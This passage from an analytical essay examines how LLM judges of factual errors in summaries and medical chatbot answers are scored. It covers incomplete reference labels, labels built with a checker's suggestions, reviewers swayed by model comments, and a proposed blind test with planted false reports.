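|---|---|---|
| Both models, against the label | 43 of 44 | 27 of 40 |
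| Gemini alone, against the label and GPT-5 Mini | 26 of 31 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone, against the label and Gemini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| All | 72 of 78 | 28 of 63 |

The reviewers nearly always accepted an error that a model pointed out, even when the other model and the original raters had found nothing wrong. Either most of the reported errors were real and easy to confirm once the relevant words were quoted, or the reviewers were quick to agree with any specific objection.

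The procedure also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, with one vote each for the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. When both models opposed the original label, they needed only one reviewer's support for a majority, so they won whenever the reviewers remained split. The reviewers had initially disagreed on 5 summaries from QAGS and 17 from SummEval, so this rule decided at most 22 cases.

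With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, but nobody rechecked the 194 undisputed summaries. Both models are scored as correct on all of them, so any labeling error found there could only lower their scores. If 5% of those labels were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would be 92%.

### From 2% precision to 90%

The largest effect of a recheck comes from *Beyond Majority Vote*, which used chatbot answers to medical questions instead of summaries. These answers had no source to compare with, so an error meant a false medical claim. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, as did GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge. Doctors, and fact-checkers who had passed a skills test on Prolific, then separately reviewed 834 sections, nearly all chosen because the raters had disagreed with one another or with the judge.

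| Who or what is scored | Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judge | Sections on which all first raters agreed | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-5 judge | Same, plus doctors' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 judge | Same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |
| Single first rater | With doctors' decisions | 87% | 21% |
| Single first rater | With fact-checkers' decisions | 75% | 20% |

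The judge's output is the same in the first three rows, and only the reference labels differ. The first raters all agreed on 1,339 sections, but they agreed on an error in only six of these. The judge flagged five of the six, a recall of 83%. Its precision was 2%, so it flagged roughly 250 sections, and about 245 of those flags counted as false alarms. The doctors and fact-checkers who reviewed the judge's flags confirmed most of them.

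Raters with such low recall would be expected to produce a result like this. Suppose three raters each independently catch 21% of the errors. All three catch an error 0.9% of the time, and all three miss it 49.3% of the time. The raters disagree on the other errors, which are dropped. Of the errors that remain, only 0.9 / (0.9 + 49.3) = 1.8% are labeled as errors. A judge with a true precision of 90% would then appear to have a precision of 1.7%.

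More generally, if the labels record a share *c* of the real errors that a checker flags, its measured precision is *c* times its true precision. A low score can therefore mean that the checker is poor or that the labels are incomplete, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone.

### The advantage of helping to make the labels

Adding a checker's findings to the labels can introduce the opposite mistake. In the medical study, people reviewed whatever the GPT-5 judge had flagged, but they did not review most of the sections where neither the judge nor the raters had found anything. The main exception was 35 such sections in which the researchers had instructed a chatbot to insert an error. Other errors that both the judge and the raters missed are absent from the labels, so the true recall of both is probably lower than the table shows.

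The researchers measured part of this advantage by running the same prompt again, nine times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Against the labels that include the doctors' decisions, median precision was 82% for GPT-5 and 83% for Gemini, compared with 90% for the original run. Median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, compared with 71% for the original run. Some of what counted as false alarms in the new runs may be real errors that nobody has reviewed. Both models still found about three times as many of the recorded errors as a single rater did.

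GenAudit's results may contain a larger advantage of the same kind. To measure the tool's accuracy, Krishna and colleagues had two annotators accept or reject corrections that its underlying model, Flan-UL2, suggested, then mark any errors it had missed. They later scored other models against the resulting labels. The table compares those scores with the models' precision on Wikipedia summaries that people corrected without Flan-UL2's suggestions.

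| Checker | Precision on Wikipedia summaries | Precision on labels made with Flan-UL2's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted with four examples | 63.9% | 28.5% |

Only Flan-UL2 improved. The two sets contain different texts, and GPT-4 also tended to rewrite more than it needed to, so the labels can't explain the whole pattern. But one would expect this pattern if the annotators accepted most of the suggestions on the screen and overlooked many errors that no suggestion pointed to. In that case, Flan-UL2's recall of 40% on these summaries is also too high.

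### Informed or swayed

A reviewer who reads a model's reason and then changes their mind may have learned something or simply given in. The medical study has examples of both. In one, a chatbot answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A doctor at first found no error, then read the judge's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The doctor had clearly learned something, because they agreed and explained that the body absorbs fat much earlier in the gut.

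Another answer stated that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. The judge flagged this as an overstatement, and a fact-checker found a hospital leaflet that recommends 30–50% more than usual for many teenagers. The doctor thought many children do need two to three times the usual intake, but still marked the section as containing a major error. Both reviews count as confirming the judge, although the fact-checker and the doctor disagreed about its first objection.

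The doctors gave a first verdict, and the survey then asked them to reconsider it in light of the comments. They found an error in 65% of their reviews at first and in 85% after reconsidering, so about three quarters of the errors did not depend on the second look. Most of the doctors who changed their verdict to "error" had first asked for more research, and the rest had found nothing wrong.

The survey was not neutral, however. Doctors already read in the first question that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, and they could go back and change their answer to it. Only doctors who had not yet found an error saw the later question about accuracy, where they were told to assume the comments were correct. At that step, the comments could therefore only increase the number of errors reported.

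The fact-checkers had to find a source and quote from it, so they should have been less likely to accept a comment just because it sounded right. They found errors in 71% of the 834 sections, compared with 83% for the doctors. Measured against the fact-checkers' decisions instead of the doctors', the first raters' precision fell from 87% to 75%, while the judge's stayed at 90%. So the doctors may have accepted the first raters' comments too readily, but this comparison gives no sign that they did the same with the judge's.

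Even the doctors did not reliably agree with one another. Two doctors reviewed the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them, nearly always on the verdict "error". Doctors chose that verdict 89% of the time, so two doctors choosing at random at that rate would agree in 80% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.05. Agreement might be better on a random sample with more correct sections, but the study did not test that.

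The researchers repeated the exercise on MedExpert, another collection of medical chatbot answers. Doctors confirmed 51 of the 65 errors (78%) that only the GPT-5 judge had flagged, and 32 of the 59 that only the original annotators had marked. Some of the confirmed errors that the annotators had not marked were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test in pregnancy), but another concerned how much bleeding is normal afterwards, which could matter a great deal. MedExpert's annotators had concentrated on possible clinical harm, so some of the errors they did not mark may have been outside their task.

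### What a blind review could settle

How far reviewers would have to be swayed to explain these results depends on how often they accept false reports. Let *s* be the share of a model's reported errors that are real, *a* the share of real ones that reviewers accept, and *b* the share of false ones that they accept. The share they accept overall is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In the recheck of QAGS and SummEval, reviewers upheld 72 of 78 "unfaithful" verdicts, or 92%. In the story experiment, raters who saw GPT-4's list of possible errors wrongly flagged 15 of 36 faithful summaries, or 42%. If the reviewers upheld every correct verdict and 42% of the wrong ones, about 87% of the verdicts were correct. For most of the verdicts to be wrong, the reviewers would have had to uphold at least 85% of the wrong ones. That is unlikely, since they had the source in front of them, so most of the corrections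 are probably right, though perhaps not as many as the reviewers accepted.

Hiding the models' output from reviewers would not give a better estimate. A reviewer who sees only the source and the summary can't be swayed by it, but may overlook the error just as the original raters did. If blind reviewers confirmed only 60% of the reported errors, the other 40% could be false reports or real errors that are hard to find.

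A more useful test would hide the source of each report from reviewers and mix in false reports, with reasons that the same model had written to sound convincing. The share of false reports that reviewers accepted would estimate *b*, and 200 false reports would be enough to measure it to within about 7 percentage points. Some reviewers could also see the suspect sentence without a reason, which would separate the effect of knowing where to look from the effect of the argument. Reviewing a random sample of undisputed summaries just as closely would help estimate how many errors both the raters and the models had missed. None of the three rechecks included false reports or such a random sample.
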